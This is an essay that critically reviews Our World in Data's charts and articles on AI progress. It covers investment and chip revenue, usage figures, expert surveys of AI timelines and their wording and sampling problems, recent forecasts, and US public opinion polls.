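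The examples still work well enough as history, but the text around them is out of date. In March 2026, the essay still stated that "AI systems are not yet able to produce long, coherent texts". By then, AI companies had been selling tools that write research reports of many pages for about a year, and Opus 4.6 was completing software tasks that take people a working day, which requires keeping long stretches of code consistent. Roser also wondered whether we will one day read a bestselling novel by an AI. That is still a fair question, because a novel needs to be interesting as well as coherent.

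The topic page still presents the 2022 essay as an introduction, and the essay has a section called "Where we are now". A careful reader will notice the date and allow for it, but a dated note beside the sentence would fix the problem without a rewrite of the essay.

### Money

Our World in Data also charts what people spend on AI and how much they use it. These figures are not capped at 100%, but they are a less direct measure of what AI can do.

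In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, Roser reports that corporate investment in AI was about 30 times as large in 2021 as eight years earlier, doubling every 20 months. He argues that because AI advanced quickly with little money and few researchers, we should expect it to keep advancing with far more of both. This is reasonable, but it would fail if the early discoveries were the easy ones, because 30 times the money might then buy only the same pace as before. Investment also mostly reflects what investors expect AI to do, and they can be wrong.

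Spending is also hard to compare across years. Roser's team debated how to adjust for inflation and settled on US consumer prices, since no price index for AI goods exists. The adjusted series shows what else the money could have bought, but not how much AI it bought. That amount probably grew faster than adjusted spending, because the cost of training a given system was falling.

The newer chart of chip sales has the same limitation. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's revenue from data centers and AI has grown 1,300-fold* compares early 2014 with early 2026. Between those dates, the company's quarterly revenue from this segment rose from $57 million to more than $75 billion, and from 5% of its total revenue to over 90%. The segment's revenue doubled about every 14 months on average, speeding up from every 16 months before 2022 to every 11 months since.

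NVIDIA has around 85% of the market for AI chips, so its revenue is a good guide to spending on them. Revenue is a rougher measure of computing power, because it also rises when NVIDIA raises its prices, and it understates the growth in computing power when chips improve at the same price. It is weaker still as evidence of what AI can do, because customers buy chips for models they have not yet built and use many chips to answer users' questions, which makes AI more available but not more capable.

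### Use

The chart of generative AI use by country, built from Microsoft's logs, reflects everyday life more closely, but it counts a chatbot visit the same whether or not the answer was useful. People in most places can use much the same models, so differences between countries may reflect internet access, language or price.

Our World in Data has three rounds of these estimates. The first two cover six months each, but the latest covers only January to March 2026. Someone who uses a chatbot once every five months would very likely be counted in a six-month round but could easily be missed in a three-month one. Unless Microsoft corrects for this, the latest round understates growth.

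Driverless taxis are better evidence, because they have to cope with real streets while carrying passengers. According to Our World in Data, passengers in California travelled under half a million miles a month in them until mid-2024 and nearly five million by September 2025, with the distance doubling about every four and a half months. Waymo, the only company behind the recent growth, needed more cars and customers to achieve it, but not a matching improvement in driving. Its former competitor Cruise stopped in late 2023 over safety and regulatory problems, so a company whose cars are not good enough can disappear from the chart. The chart does not include crashes per mile, which a reader would need to judge how well the remaining cars drive.

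## Surveys of experts and of the public

In Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), Roser collects forecasts of when AI might match people at every task. The main chart shows 356 answers to a summer 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Each vertical line marks the date by which one expert sees a 50% chance that human-level AI exists. Half of the experts gave a date before 2061, and 90% gave one within the next 100 years. A few think human-level AI will never exist.

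The survey defined human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether such machines were feasible, regardless of what employers did with them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A line at 2061 means the expert gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by that year, not that they predict it will arrive then. An expert can be very uncertain about the date. In a similar survey from 2019, the average respondent gave a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2105.

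Some of the dates are also calculations. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance in 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who answered 10%, 20% and 40% never named a date for 50%, so Charlie Giattino, who prepared the data for Roser, had to work one out. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves:

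F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that human-level AI exists by year t. The group's forecast is 2059, the year in which F(t) reaches one half. The two methods therefore differ by about two years, far less than the effect of changing the question.

### The chart of 1,128 people

Roser then adds four more forecasts, bringing the total to what he describes as the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 experts from three surveys, 315 users of the forecasting website Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The two added surveys are *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. Each of the five forecasts uses a different definition.

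| Forecast | Made in | What has to exist | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | AI that does 99% of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 |
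| Metaculus | 2022 | An "Artificial General Intelligence", publicly announced | 2040 |
| Cotra | 2020, revised 2022 | Software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050, then 2040 |

Small differences in definition can change the forecast date substantially. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, respondents expected AI to manage 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Our World in Data charted the 99% answers because it judged them the most comparable with the other surveys. They are the closest to AI Impacts' "every task", but Zhang and colleagues used a 90% threshold, which would put the 2018 survey's date at 2043.

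The total of 1,128 overstates the number of separate opinions in the chart. Each expert has a line, but the Metaculus users appear as one combined estimate, which hides their disagreements. Cotra's several dates come from different scenarios of one model. Some experts may be counted twice, because AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2019 survey to answer again in 2022.

Roser includes Metaculus because its users practise forecasting and the site tracks how well they do, although they aren't AI experts. He quotes the other definitions in an appendix but refers readers to Metaculus for its definition. He understates how unstable the forecast was. In the main text he writes that it shortened by about a decade in the spring of 2022, but in an endnote he gives a fall from 2058 in March to 2040 in July, which is 18 years.

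Cotra derived her dates by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, then extending past trends to find when someone could afford it. One of her hypotheses is that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs up to the age of about 32, or 10^9 seconds. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the total is 10^24 FLOP. The model with the most training computation on Our World in Data's chart in January 2025 had already used 50 times that. If a brain performs 10^18 operations per second, the total is 10^27 FLOP, about 20 times what that model used. Cotra calls the idea of a single figure for brain computation "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

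In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's estimates for the arrival of transformative AI ranged from 2040, in her "most aggressive plausible" scenario, to 2090. Two years later, 2040 was her central estimate, so the early end of her 2020 range was probably too late.

Hers is the only model on the chart, and others give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists one based on emulating a whole brain, with a median of 2064, and one based on counting scientific insights, with a median after 3000. A third, by Tom Davidson, has a median after 2100. Roser links to Davidson's report under "Other studies" but doesn't plot it. The chart would have shown much less agreement if it had included these models.

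Max Roser concludes that most of those who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years, but the surveys he charts asked about human-level AI rather than transformative AI. Machines that could do every task might change little if nobody adopted them, and AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption. A system could also match the Industrial Revolution's impact without being able to do every human task, such as wiring a house. Most of the 812 respondents are AI researchers, who do not necessarily study when such systems will arrive.

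### Who answered, and which question

Elsewhere Roser is more cautious, warning that experts often forecast their own field badly. He cites Wilbur Wright, who recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years and was flying two years later. Roser concludes from the surveys only that experts disagree widely about dates but mostly take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. Even that conclusion depends on the experts who answered being similar to those who didn't.

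AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 responded, or 17%. Only 356 gave complete answers to the question on the chart. Part of that drop does not bias the results, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. The 83% who never responded are a bigger concern. Roser notes that in similar surveys, researchers found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in things like citations and years in the field. That is some reassurance, but people with similar citation counts can have opposite views on AI.

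The same doubt arose about the next round, in 2023, which had a response rate of 15%. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who worry little about AI had not opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar suspicion that the results were biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* on the method that people underestimated the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings, though it conceded that its 2022 write-up had been terse. These criticisms matter most for the questions about risk. It is less clear whether such a bias would make the forecast dates earlier or later, since a researcher can be unworried because AI seems far off or because it seems likely to go well.

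The effect of wording is easier to measure, and it is large. In every round, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that respondents in the 2016 round put all occupations 122 years away and all tasks about 45. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks, 104 years apart, although both groups were researchers at the same conferences.

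Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may be one cause. In the occupations version, people first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then think of a job that machines would take over last, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They also weren't told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

A small change in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

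Roser reports the 2016 gap in his appendix and notes that the 2022 figure wasn't out yet, but his charts use only the tasks question. AI Impacts had warned that its 2059 date was probably too early for this reason, and Grace (2022) called her summary biased because it left out the occupations data. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis, recommends combining the two questions and shading the middle half of individual forecasts. A combined median for 2022 would fall between 2060 and 2164.

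Whether Roser is right that more than half of experts see an even chance of human-level AI by the 2060s depends on which question they were asked. His weaker conclusion, that the field doesn't regard the idea as fantasy, is better supported. In 2023, respondents to the occupations question still gave an average chance of 10% by 2037. Many of them may have given it no chance, but the average would be lower if the field as a whole dismissed the idea.

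### How the dates have moved

The 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT's release, drew 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, up from two in the previous survey. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks came forward from 2060 to 2047. It moved 13 years in about 14 months, after moving one year in the previous six. The equivalent date for all occupations came forward from 2164 to 2116. The extra venues don't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new ones.

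It is hard to tell exactly what the researchers had changed their minds about. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. The predicted dates for these tasks were only one year earlier on average in the second survey, and eleven of them were later.

AI Impacts has since reported another round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the headline. A copy of Roser's Our World in Data article archived on 25 November 2025 was still dated February 2023 and still described the 2022 survey as the most recent, although Grace had summarised the 2023 results in January 2024. The article gave a date of 2061, while the same group of surveyors had been reporting 2047 for almost two years. Roser had also planned to add dates for higher probabilities, such as 80%, in future updates, but the archived copy doesn't have them.

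His warning about experts has held up better than the dates they forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Most forecasters also expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

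In Todd's comparison, superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave some of the slowest forecasts of AI progress, as did the general public. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still too slow. This weakens Roser's case for adding Metaculus, because general forecasting skill doesn't seem to have helped much. However, the comparison covers one short period, and its outcomes are linked, so anyone who underestimated the models on one test would probably do so on the others. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

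### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts even earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

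The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, some 20 years later than the date Lifland and colleagues gave. Different definitions explain part of this gap, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, while Lifland and colleagues refer to white-collar work.

Timing probably explains more of the difference. The researchers answered in October 2023. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is a single study of one company from three years later, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model, so they concluded that the model had been too slow. But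 METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", was a guess.

The group's forecasts can also move for reasons other than faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considers an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier.

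Naam thinks forecasts of this kind don't reflect real work. By his comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario implies 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for tasks inside their companies.

Views also depend on how close people are to the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then do at least 80% of their current work. The staff presumably know more about what is coming, but people who expected little from AI would also be less likely to apply to an AI company.

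### What Americans think of AI

In his November 2026 article, Roser was more careful about sampling and wording than he had been with the expert surveys. He included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them opt in. Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos used randomly recruited panels. To show how wrong opt-in polls can be, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a random sample and found 3%.

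All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In Quinnipiac's, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. Because the surveys asked such different questions, their agreement is good evidence that the mood is negative.

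Two of Roser's other points are less secure. He writes that concern outweighed excitement by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026. But, as he notes, the 2021 question was worded differently. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. He also writes that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. But Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially" do so, and 35% said only "somewhat", an answer people could give even if they considered the threat very unlikely.

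### Could the same safeguards work for experts?

AI Impacts meets the rule against opt-in samples because nobody could volunteer for its survey. Its staff randomly divided the authors at two major conferences between their own survey and another team's, and emailed everyone whose address they could find. The survey's weakness is that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Pollsters can correct for this more easily because they can weight their results to match the known make-up of the US adult population.

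Researchers could do some weighting of the expert responses using the lists of authors. This might matter because, in all three rounds, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. If one of these groups replied less often, weighting would shift the forecast date, but it could not correct for differences of opinion within a group.

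Roser's other safeguard, comparing several wordings, would have changed *AI timelines* much more. Americans' answers pointed the same way on every question, but experts' answers put human-level AI within the lifetime of people now at school under one wording and in the next century under another. A chart with both versions side by side would have shown this difference, and the data for it have existed since the full 2022 results came out.

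Even a perfect sample would only establish what researchers believe. That is enough for a poll about how people feel, but it doesn't show whether a forecast is accurate. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. For example, they expected at least an even chance that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. Our World in Data could test these forecasts by charting the predicted dates beside the dates on which AI first did each task.
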